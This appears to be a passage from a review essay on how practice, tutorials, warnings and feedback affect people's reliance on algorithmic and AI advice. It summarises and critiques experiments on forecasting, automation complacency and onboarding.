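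Tse and colleagues describe the fall in reliance on the good algorithm as algorithm aversion. But the students who saw only their own record had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. They more likely had expected to do worse than they did, and the researchers use the same reasoning to explain why students without practice relied on the algorithms more. Students rated their forecasts against the algorithm's on a scale from −5 (much less accurate) to 5 (much more accurate). With the good algorithm, the rating was −1.0 without practice and −0.6 after students saw their own record. With the bad algorithm, it rose from −0.7 to 1.2.

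Students who made larger errors in practice relied more on the good algorithm. When students could adjust freely, they gave the good algorithm 0.05 more weight than the bad one if they hadn't practised, and 0.26 more if they had seen their own record. Practice therefore helped people decide which algorithm deserved more reliance, but it also made them favour their own forecasts. The experiment doesn't show whether they could tell an algorithm's good forecasts from its bad ones.

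Seeing the good algorithm's errors as well did not reduce reliance further. This seems to contradict Dietvorst's results, but participants in the two experiments had different expectations. Tse's students already knew the algorithm's average error. In Dietvorst's Study 3b, people with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6 correctly. Errors may reduce reliance mainly when people expected far fewer, although neither experiment tested this directly.

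On the ten practice stocks, the bad algorithm's average error happened to be 10.1%, well below the 18.4% given in the instructions. Students who saw these practice results picked its forecasts more often than students who saw only their own record (0.277 against 0.198). As with Dietvorst's participants, chance results in a short practice stage changed what people did afterwards.

### Too much reliance on the bad algorithm

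Practice roughly halved the increase in error caused by the bad algorithm, but students' forecasts still got worse after they saw its advice. When students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, the average error of those without practice rose from 8.2% before seeing the algorithm's forecast to 10.3% after. The error rose from 6.6% to 7.8% for students who had seen their own record in practice, and from 7.1% to 8.0% for those who had seen both records.

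Giving a bad algorithm some weight can improve a forecast. If a student's errors average 8%, the algorithm's average 18.4%, and the errors are independent and neither set tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the algorithm is about 0.16, close to the 0.17 that students gave after practice when they could adjust freely. But their final forecasts in that task were also less accurate than their first ones, so the errors can't have cancelled out in this way. Users can't tell from the two average errors alone whether the errors will cancel out.

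Reliance may have fallen partly because students got better at forecasting. With the bad algorithm, the first forecasts of students who had practised with their own record had an error of 6.6%, compared with 8.2% for those who hadn't practised. Someone who has improved has good reason to rely less on the same algorithm. The experiment can't separate the effect of better forecasting from the effect of learning one's own record.

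Tse's team suggested that people might stop relying on poor algorithms if they had to pay for the advice. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* by selling participants stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants offered the most for the algorithmic forecasts, although these were no more accurate than the others. They also paid more than the advice was worth to them.

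### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Tse's students had both a stated figure and a practice record as evidence about the algorithm, and the two didn't always agree. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested what people do when such figures conflict. Participants, recruited online, read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. After the first 20 dates, a screen showed how many they and the model had each got right. It gave no results for individual dates, so the first half worked as a practice stage with summary feedback.

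In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the researchers gave some participants no accuracy figure and told others that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model scored 80% in the first half. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they saw its score and 1.4% afterwards, so seeing the score weakened the figure's effect but did not remove it.

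A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. When the model got every date right in the first half, its stated accuracy still affected how often people followed it in the second half. When it got only 55% right, its stated accuracy had no detectable effect.

The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of luck. The model got 55%, 80% or 100% right in the first half, and all 1,042 participants then received identical advice in the second. People who had seen the higher scores followed that advice more often, whether the researchers had told them to expect 50% or 90% accuracy. With stated accuracies this far apart, the one people were given also affected how often they followed the advice, even after they had seen a score of 55%.

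People can reasonably use both an AI's stated accuracy and its record in practice trials to judge how accurate it is. In the beta-binomial model, someone who gives a stated accuracy of 90% the weight of 20 trials, and then sees the AI get 11 of 20 trials right (55%), should estimate its accuracy at 72.5%. Someone who started from 50% with the same weight should estimate 52.5%. People may give a short record or an advertised figure more weight than it deserves, but the experiments don't measure those weights.

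Yin and colleagues also looked at whose reliance rose after the scores appeared. Their data best fitted the idea that people compared the model's score with their own and followed the model more if it had scored higher, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy. Dietvorst's participants reacted differently to seeing the model do better. One possible reason is that they watched it miss 10 or 15 times in a row by varying amounts, whereas Yin's participants saw only two totals. Yin's participants could also keep their own answer whenever they wanted, so they gave up less control by following the model more often.

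None of this shows that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Yin's measure counts every switch to the model's answer, including switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Longer practice

Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, gave people more practice. Their 167 online participants predicted school pupils' grades 30 times, and each time saw the correct grade and the AI's prediction. Some had a good AI, and others had a poor one that was at best about as accurate as most people. In the 30 test trials that followed, participants with the good AI changed their answers more after seeing its predictions than those with the poor AI did. Errors fell significantly only with the good AI.

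The researchers conclude that people had learned how good their AI was. That is plausible, but every participant practised, so the experiment can't show that they learned it from practice. The researchers also measured how many points people moved their answers, not how much weight they gave the advice. Someone whose first answer is far from the AI's can move further while giving the advice the same weight. This problem weakens the related finding that people who made larger errors at first were more influenced by the AI.

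Participants' own predictions did not become more accurate over the 30 practice trials. So if practice changed how much they relied on the AI, it was because they learned about the AI or about their own limits.

### Trained experts

*Training and AI Aversion*, an undated seminar abstract from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports a two-stage experiment comparing trained experts with people who had equal experience of a prediction task but no training. The experts were slightly more willing to use an AI's advice. They also reacted more strongly to its performance, giving its advice less weight after a case in which it did worse than they did and more after it outperformed them.

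In follow-up studies, the penalty for poor performance was larger than the reward for good performance, and the penalty spread to unrelated tasks. Biswas's participants similarly carried their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is weak evidence about how much training matters. But if the result holds, a short practice stage could mislead experts more than novices, because experts react more to the same few cases.

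### Showing failures on purpose

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators worry about a different problem, complacency. A complacent operator trusts an automated system too much and stops checking it. The operator may then miss a fault because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error).

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether failures during training could prevent this. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent readings.

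The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of the students saw it detect all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
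|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. By the second, the students who had received only a warning had nearly caught up, because they had now seen the aid fail. They apparently learned as much from one failure during the task as the others had from two in training. The benefit of training was that students saw the aid fail before a missed fault could do any harm.

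Commission errors did not fall. About three quarters of the students in each group accepted the wrong diagnosis. Students who had seen missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. They had learned that the alarm could fail but did not conclude that the diagnoses could also be wrong.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same research group in which participants instead saw wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later checked diagnoses more carefully than people who had only received a warning, but they did no more checking than that group when the aid showed no alarm. Seeing one kind of failure therefore seems to teach people only about that kind. The researchers recommend that training include failures of every function the operator will rely on.

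This is closer to discrimination than anything in the forecasting experiments, because operators became more careful about the part of the system that had failed without changing their reliance on the other part. But the study had only 23 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect on commission errors. It also didn't measure how often they rejected correct diagnoses, so it can't show whether the training caused under-reliance.

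The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency in novices or experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent omission and commission errors. Bahner's results partly support this. Most students who had hours of practice and an explicit warning, but had never seen the aid fail, missed the first silent failure. But practice that included failures reduced, though did not eliminate, one of the two kinds of error.

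### How long an early failure matters

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined whether the effect of an early failure lasts, using the same spacecraft simulation with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong, and it then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The other half saw only correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

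Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The researchers examined trust and checking in the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, who worked for two hours. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, without reaching the level of the group that had seen no failure. But students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, against 92% for the others, and this difference held throughout the session. The researchers did not detect any extra time spent on this checking.

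The researchers had predicted that a longer run of correct diagnoses would make people more complacent, but the results did not support this. Among students who had seen no failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to suggest that long runs make people more careful.

The experiment shows that the effect of an early failure can last two hours, but it doesn't show that a failure matters more when it comes first, because no group saw its first failure in the middle of the session and then faced another.

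Checking didn't always help, either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to recognize the error. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Training that only makes people click on more readings won't prevent this kind of error.

### Why one field calls it a bias and another a remedy

Dietvorst's participants and Bahner's operators both relied less on an automated system after seeing it fail. Dietvorst's team treats this drop in reliance as a harmful mistake, while Bahner's team recommends exposure to failures as training. The disagreement comes largely from differences in what the two groups could do once they had become more doubtful of the system.

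A person predicting a student's success cannot check the model's answer and can only fall back on their own prediction, which is usually worse. But an operator who doubts the aid can check the tank levels to see whether it is right. Suppose that an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and its user, working alone, is right in 60. A user who accepts every recommendation gets 90 right. If seeing the aid fail during practice leads the user to work alone, the score falls to 60. If it leads the user to check every recommendation, and the checks correct 8 of the 10 errors without causing the user to reject good advice, the score rises to 98.

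In the first case, seeing the failure only made people rely less on the AI, while in the second it led to checks that helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Many uses of AI fall between the two. For example, a vet can look at an X-ray again after the AI marks a finding, but a second look may not settle whether the finding is there.

The two fields also start from different problems. Dietvorst's model was better than the people using it, so the researchers looked for people who relied on it too little. Bahner's aid was usually right but occasionally failed in ways that operators could catch, so the researchers looked for people who relied on it too much. Neither design could detect the opposite error, because Dietvorst's studies included no bad model that people would have been right to avoid, and Bahner's study did not measure unnecessary rejections of good advice. Tse's experiment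 included both a good and a bad algorithm. After the same practice, people relied less on both, which was useful for the bad algorithm but questionable for the good one.

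## Tutorials and instruction before the task

The students in Bahner's study who saw alarms fail in training learned that the alarm could fail, but not that the diagnoses could also be wrong. A tutorial can state such a lesson directly, so people don't have to work it out from a few cases. Researchers have tried teaching people about their own limits, the AI's errors, the patterns the AI uses, the kinds of cases where the AI does better than they do, and AI in general.

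### The user's own limits

People who overrate their own skill may reject good advice because they think they don't need it. The tendency of the worst performers to overrate themselves is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether a tutorial could correct this overconfidence.

Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages. In one passage, a physician notes that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in one country than in two others of similar population, and concludes that people there get fewer ulcers. The correct answer is the extra fact that would most strengthen this argument. Participants chose one of four answers, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. They answered six questions, then four, then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six,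 and after each of those sets participants estimated how many they had got right.

The middle four questions were the tutorial. After each question, about half the participants saw a screen with the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own. If they had answered incorrectly, the screen also explained why the correct answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

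In the first set, people who overestimated their score agreed with the AI on 59% of questions, compared with 69% for those who judged their score correctly. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for the accurate group. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, concludes that misjudging one's own competence can cause under-reliance. But under-reliance could also have caused the overestimation. The AI was more accurate than most participants, so people who rejected its advice tended to score lower, which made any given estimate of their score more likely to be too high.

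After the tutorial, people judged their own scores more accurately. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The table shows how these people relied on the AI before and after the tutorial.

| | Underestimated themselves (37 people) | Overestimated themselves (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 68% → 70% | 60% → 57% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 47% → 48% | 31% → 36% |
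| Relative AI reliance | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |
| Accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |

The level of reliance hardly changed in either group. But people who had underestimated themselves became worse at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, while people who had overestimated themselves became better. The declines were statistically significant, but the improvements did not meet the researchers' threshold, which they had tightened because they were testing several hypotheses. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led the underestimators to think, wrongly, that they were better than the AI.

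A simpler explanation is that people's scores changed by chance. The researchers sorted people into these groups by comparing their estimates with their scores on only six questions. Someone who always expects to get four right counts as an underestimator after scoring five by good luck, and as an overestimator after scoring three by bad luck. In the next set, the lucky person's score will tend to fall and the unlucky person's to rise, with or without a tutorial. The improvement in self-assessment has the same problem, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. The figures for self-reliance are especially noisy, since the AI gave wrong advice on only two questions in each set.

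A fairer test compares everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, because He's team assigned the tutorial at random. On the last six questions, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or any measure of reliance. The researchers think the benefit to some participants cancelled out the harm to others, but a tutorial with no effect on anyone would have produced the same result.

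The researchers also report that changes in self-assessment explained 59% of the variation in how much the overestimators' accuracy improved. Some of that follows from how they define self-assessment, which is a person's estimated score minus their actual score. It falls automatically when the actual score rises and the estimate stays the same.

### The AI's errors

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had users look for faults in the AI's reasoning in a debugging exercise, hoping to teach them to judge each piece of advice critically. The 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first giving their own answer and then seeing the AI's. They judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of each ten.

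The debugging stage had eight more reviews. For each one, participants saw the AI's prediction and the ten words that had influenced it most, coloured to show whether each word pointed to a fake or a genuine review. Using written guidelines on spotting fakes, they corrected any colours they thought were wrong and said whether they thought the prediction was right. They then learned whether the prediction was right and which colours they should have changed. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way and got no feedback.

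Debugging did not help. Participants' accuracy fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. They switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. Relative AI reliance fell from 38% to 30%, and relative self-reliance, which should have risen if people had become better at spotting bad advice, fell from 64% to 61%. These changes in reliance were not significant and did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Tiredness may have contributed, since the average session lasted 51 minutes.

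The researchers also varied the order of the eight reviews. Some participants saw the AI's mistakes first, some saw its successes first, and some saw a random order. Those who saw the mistakes first had the largest fall in relative AI reliance, from 43% to 29%. Their estimate of how many of the ten predictions were right fell from 6.0 to 5.6, while the estimate of those who saw the successes first rose from 5.9 to 6.1. Afterwards, 14 of the 60 people who had seen the successes first matched or beat the AI's 80% accuracy without simply accepting all its advice, compared with 9 of the 58 who had seen the mistakes first and 11 of the 57 in the control group. A direct comparison of the orders found no significant difference, though the pattern is what one would expect if first impressions matter.

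The choice of debugging reviews may have mattered more than their order. The AI was right on only four of the eight, compared with 80% in the main task. Participants already underestimated the AI's accuracy, putting it at about 60%, so the tutorial gave them more reason to doubt it. The AI was also wrong on half of the questions in the logic tutorial. A tutorial needs to include errors to show what they look like, but users may take its error rate as typical unless it also gives the real one.

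### The patterns the AI uses

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people what the AI had learned about the task, rather than teaching them about its mistakes. Their AI could tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones with 86% accuracy, far better than people can. One of its clues was the word "Chicago", since people who invent a hotel stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it. Someone who doesn't know this may be puzzled when the AI highlights the word.

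One tutorial was a list of guidelines, for example that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and that genuine ones give more detail about the room. Participants had to keep the list open for at least 30 seconds. Another type of tutorial used ten example reviews. Participants judged each review and then saw the correct answer, the AI's prediction and the ten most important words, in red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one.

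In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 new reviews without help from the AI. One group had no training, one read the guidelines, and three saw examples. Of these three, one saw randomly chosen examples, one saw examples chosen to cover as many of the AI's important words as possible, and one saw examples that repeated important words at intervals. The last group had both the guidelines and the examples with repeated words.

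People got about 60% of the reviews right whichever tutorial they had. All five trained groups did better than people without training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and the random examples, so choosing the examples carefully brought no clear benefit. How useful people find a tutorial is a poor guide to how well it works. About 90% of the people who had both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful, even though their gain in accuracy wasn't significant.

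Interviews with 16 students may explain why the examples taught so little. All the interviewees who had seen the examples were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. One remembered that "Chicago" and "my husband" meant a fake but could "not find a rhyme or reason" for this.

In the second experiment, all 480 participants had the combined tutorial, and the researchers varied how much help they got afterwards. Coloured highlights raised accuracy to about 70%. Accuracy did not rise significantly further when participants also saw the AI's predictions, the guidelines and a statement that the AI was about 86% accurate. Participants who saw the predictions could have scored about 86% by accepting all of them, so even after the tutorial they must have rejected many correct predictions.

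The third experiment compared people with and without a tutorial, all of whom saw highlighted words while they judged the reviews. The tutorial raised people's accuracy. Highlights from a simple model helped people more than highlights from a more accurate but more complex one.

But these participants never saw the AI's predictions, and none of the three experiments compared trained and untrained people who did. The study therefore shows that tutorials can make people slightly better at the task, but it doesn't show how tutorials affect reliance. The example tutorials were also unlikely to teach people when to overrule the AI, because its predictions on the chosen examples were all correct.

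Teaching people the AI's patterns could make its errors harder to catch. Someone who learns to distrust reviews that mention "Chicago" will misjudge some of the same genuine reviews as the AI, and may then treat the AI's agreement as confirmation. Lai and colleagues hope instead that people who understand a pattern will notice when it doesn't apply, such as when a review of a New York hotel mentions Chicago only as a comparison. They didn't test either possibility.

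### Where the AI is better than the user

A vet who knows that an AI does badly on blurred images can tell when to overrule it. To teach this, someone first has to find out where the AI does better or worse than its users. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses the lessons automatically.

The algorithm relies on a simple model of learning. People start with a rough rule about when to use the AI. When an example shows them that the AI is better or worse than they are, they apply that lesson to similar cases and keep their old rule for all the others. The algorithm uses a set of cases with known answers and works in four steps:

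1. For each case, it works out whether the user or the AI is less likely to be wrong.
2. For each possible teaching example, it draws regions of different sizes around the example and calculates how many errors the user would avoid by applying the lesson throughout each region.
3. It rejects any region in which too many cases call for the opposite decision.
4. It adds the example and region that would prevent the most errors, and then repeats the search for the next lesson.

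This method doesn't always find the best set of lessons. But if the same decision is right for every case within a region, and people's learning matches the model, the chosen lessons prevent at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the errors that the best set of the same size would prevent.

The researchers tested the lessons on people recruited online, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they could give their own answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The AI was a simulation that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the rest.

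Fifty people worked through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. Finally, they wrote down a rule about when to use the AI and could look at it during the 15 test questions. Another 50 people had lessons based on an older method of choosing examples. The last 50 had no lessons but, unlike the other two groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

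The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. The average was 58.2 with the new lessons, 52.9 with the older method and 57.6 without lessons. The lessons may have made up for not seeing the AI's answers, but the experiment can't show this because no group lacked both lessons and the AI's answers.

Only half of the people who had the new lessons wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic. Those who did scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the others. This difference doesn't prove that the rules helped, because careful readers would probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly.

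The results for the button are less encouraging. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so someone who pressed the button at random would score about 47 on the questions where they pressed it. People who had the new lessons scored 51 on those questions, and those with accurate rules scored 53. Given the margins of error, neither score is clearly better than chance. The lessons do seem to have helped people recognise which questions they could answer themselves, since they scored 68 on the ones they chose to answer, compared with 58 for people without lessons.

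In a second study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote the rules for the users. As in the first study, they looked for regions of similar cases in which people could avoid errors by using the AI more or less than they already did. A language model then described each region in words, based on 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The algorithm found the outside example that fitted the description best and the inside example that fitted it worst, and the language model used them to revise the description. For example, a description of highways at night became one of uncongested highways at night after the algorithm found a busy city street that matched the first version too well.

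The main task was to decide whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the training, which the researchers call onboarding, users first tried a few photographs alone. They then saw a card stating that the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%, with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph. Each lesson after that had three steps:

1. The user judged a photograph from one of the regions, with the AI's answer on the screen.
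2. The user found out whether they and the AI were right.
3. The user saw a description of the region, more photographs from it, how accurate people and the AI were there, and whether to rely on the AI.

At the end, users repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. There was little room for improvement, because in the researchers' simulations a user who followed ten of these rules exactly would have been right about 82% of the time, only 4 percentage points above the AI alone.

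The lessons probably mattered more than the card, which had little advice that people could use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights but only 62% on those with one to four, and anyone who could count the lights would already know the answer. For kinds of photograph that users could recognise without knowing the answer, such as those with no cars or those taken in daylight, the AI's accuracy ranged only from 75% to 83%.

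Onboarding had no effect in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5, which was right on 69% of them. Showing people the recommendations during the task without onboarding worsened their performance. The researchers had deliberately included subjects in which the model was unusually strong or weak, so people could have learned when to rely on it. Onboarding may not have helped because the model gave a one-sentence explanation with every answer, which could have persuaded people even in its weak subjects, but the experiment didn't test this.

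### General lessons and warnings

The simplest instruction to give is about AI in general, because the same lesson can be used with any system. Chiang and Yin (2022) tested lessons in machine-learning literacy, meaning a basic understanding of how AI models learn and where they go wrong. According to He and colleagues' summary, a tutorial in a suitable form could help some people rely on a model more appropriately. They also describe an experiment by Chiang's team in which a short lesson reduced over-reliance on the model in cases unlike those it had learned from. The lesson explained that a model can perform better on some kinds of data than on others. This gave people a reason to doubt the model's advice on unfamiliar cases in particular, though it can help only if they notice that a case is unfamiliar.

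*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether a plain warning to stay sceptical would protect people when an AI's advice got worse. The 131 participants sorted either geometric shapes into two types or images into real and fake, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice. The researchers made up the advice, but participants believed it came from an AI.

Before the second session, the researchers told all participants that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. They also told the sceptical group that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, and that intuition was a useful guide even when the errors weren't obvious. They advised this group to use the AI but to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45%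 of the time in the next three, and 90% again in the last three.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Final answer matched incorrect advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 40 | 41 |

The warning therefore changed neither the level of reliance nor discrimination by much. The researchers also measured how well participants told the two categories apart, compared with their own performance without advice. Incorrect advice harmed both groups about equally, but correct advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the neutral group, so the warning may have slightly reduced the benefit of good advice.

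The warning may have failed because participants had no way to act on it. The researchers chose at random which advice would be wrong, so the AI was not especially unreliable on any kind of image. Participants could catch an error only if they already knew the answer, and being more careful would not give them that knowledge.

Participants noticed that the advice had got worse. Their trust fell and did not recover when the advice improved, but their performance returned to its earlier level.

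Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to chatbot disclaimers, which warn that answers may be wrong. They cite a 2024 study in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another from the same year in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance. Timing may explain the difference, but the first study measured attitudes and the second measured reliance. Lower over-reliance would also be an improvement only if people kept accepting the correct answers.

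Lessons for chatbot users have also had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson made students better at regulating their use of a chatbot in a science task. The paper cites a 2025 trial in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a student may plan and check their use of a chatbot more carefully and still accept a wrong answer that they lack the knowledge to question.

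Ibrahim and colleagues recommend correcting specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a chatbot's explanation always reflects how it reached its answer. They also suggest telling the public in plain language how well a model is likely to perform, because few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own questions. Users could find this information easier to act on than a general warning if it describes kinds of questions they recognise.

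### Better discrimination or just more or less reliance?

None of these experiments clearly shows that a tutorial improved discrimination. The best candidate is the onboarding for the traffic-light task, which taught participants about kinds of photograph they could recognise. But participants may have followed the AI more often because it was more accurate than they were and they had read this on the card. With an AI that is right 78% of the time, following nine more recommendations per hundred would raise accuracy by about five points, even if people chose them at random. Without following more advice, people would need to improve their discrimination by about 15 points to get the same gain. Better discrimination and more frequent agreement with the AI may both have contributed.

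Chiang's lesson about unfamiliar data is the other promising case. It lowered reliance where the model was more likely to fail. If people continued to follow good advice elsewhere, the lesson would help them tell good advice from bad.

The debugging exercise, if it had any effect, lowered reliance on an AI that people already relied on too little. The warning to stay sceptical barely changed reliance. Both gave people reasons to doubt the AI without a dependable way to tell when it was wrong. The onboarding and Chiang's lesson did more to show people which cases deserved doubt, although the exam questions show that even detailed lessons of this kind don't always help.

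## Feedback after each decision

Feedback after each decision lets people keep adjusting how much they rely on AI advice, rather than depending on what a tutorial or a few practice cases taught them. In some experiments, outcome feedback made people depart from a good decision rule, but in others people came to follow a good algorithm more.

### Departing from a good rule

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people a simple rule that made correct predictions 70% of the time. They told participants how accurate the rule was and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Participants who learned the outcome after each prediction departed from the rule more often and made less accurate predictions than those who didn't.

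Arkes's team suggested that feedback makes people more likely to change strategy after a wrong prediction, as Sieck and Arkes (2005) recount in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Users of a rule that is right 70% of the time will often see it fail. But when chance affects the outcome, even a good strategy sometimes gives a wrong prediction, so someone who changes strategy after an error may be giving up the best one available.

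Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a user who always follows the rule is right 70% of the time. A user who drops the rule for one case after each failure is right 64% of the time overall if they guess in those cases, and 58% if they choose the opposite of what the rule recommends.

According to Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Arkes's team simulated the data so that any information the rule left out was random. Participants therefore had no way to tell when the rule was wrong and nothing to gain by departing from it, so the experiment couldn't show whether feedback teaches people to spot a rule's mistakes.

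Paying people for accuracy also made them do worse. Participants who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction got 63% right, compared with 66% for those who earned nothing. Telling people beforehand that the rule was more accurate than human judgement led them to use it more and make better predictions.

Feedback had a similar effect in Peterson and Pitz's (1986) *Effect of Input From a Mechanical Model on Clinical Judgment*, an experiment with 20 MBA students. The students predicted how many games a baseball team had won from three of its statistics. Before each prediction, they saw an estimate from a model of their own earlier predictions. The estimates made the students more accurate, but still less accurate than the model. Their predictions differed most from the model's when the three statistics conflicted, and outcome feedback increased the difference.

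### Learning to delegate

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, found the opposite trend with an algorithm that was also right 70% of the time. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students at a German university forecast whether a share price would rise or fall, or let the algorithm forecast for them. Students earned 50 cents for each correct forecast, whether they or the algorithm made it.

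The students knew how the price came about:

price = 32*A* + *B* − 18*C* + 44*D* + a random amount

The students saw the values of *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* before each round. The algorithm put these into the formula, assumed the random amount would be zero, and compared the result with the last price. The students had a pocket calculator and could have done the same, but only five consistently did. The others could look at a chart of past prices, but it gave no useful clue to the next movement, so a forecast based on it was right about half the time.

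After each round, students saw how the price had changed, how much they had earned so far, and how much they would have earned by always delegating.

| Rounds | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 | 31–35 | 36–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts delegated | 25% | 42% | 46% | 49% | 51% | 52% | 50% | 51% |

Delegation doubled, and almost all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds. In the last five rounds, 79 students delegated more than they had in the first five, 17 delegated less and 47 delegated the same amount.

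At the end, students still made just under half of their forecasts without the algorithm. Filiz and colleagues conclude that just under half of the students still didn't want to use it, but the figure would have been about the same if every student had delegated to the algorithm every other round.

Accuracy also rose less than delegation. If students' own forecasts were right half the time, raising delegation from 25% to 51% would have raised their expected accuracy only from 55% to 60%. Always delegating would have raised it to 70%.

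### Does comparative feedback explain the difference?

One difference between the two experiments is that students in Filiz's could see how much they would have earned by always delegating. This could stop people from overreacting to single errors, because a student who has just watched the algorithm fail can also see that it is still €2 ahead.

The comparison takes time to become reliable. The algorithm gains an average of 10 cents a round on a student who guesses every round. The chance that it isn't ahead is still 36% after five rounds, but falls to about 12% after 20. This fits the timing of the students' learning. Davis and Kottemann (1995) also found, in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, that comparative feedback increased the use of a decision rule.

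However, Filiz's experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show that feedback caused the increase, let alone which part of the feedback did. Students may have delegated more because they got tired of forecasting or gave up looking for patterns in the price chart.

The two groups also started from very different levels of reliance. Filiz's students delegated only a quarter of their forecasts at first, so their reliance had much more room to rise than to fall. Arkes's participants seem to have followed the rule most of the time. If there are two possible answers and a rule is right 70% of the time, someone who departs from it at random in one case out of ten gets 66% right, which is what the unpaid participants scored.

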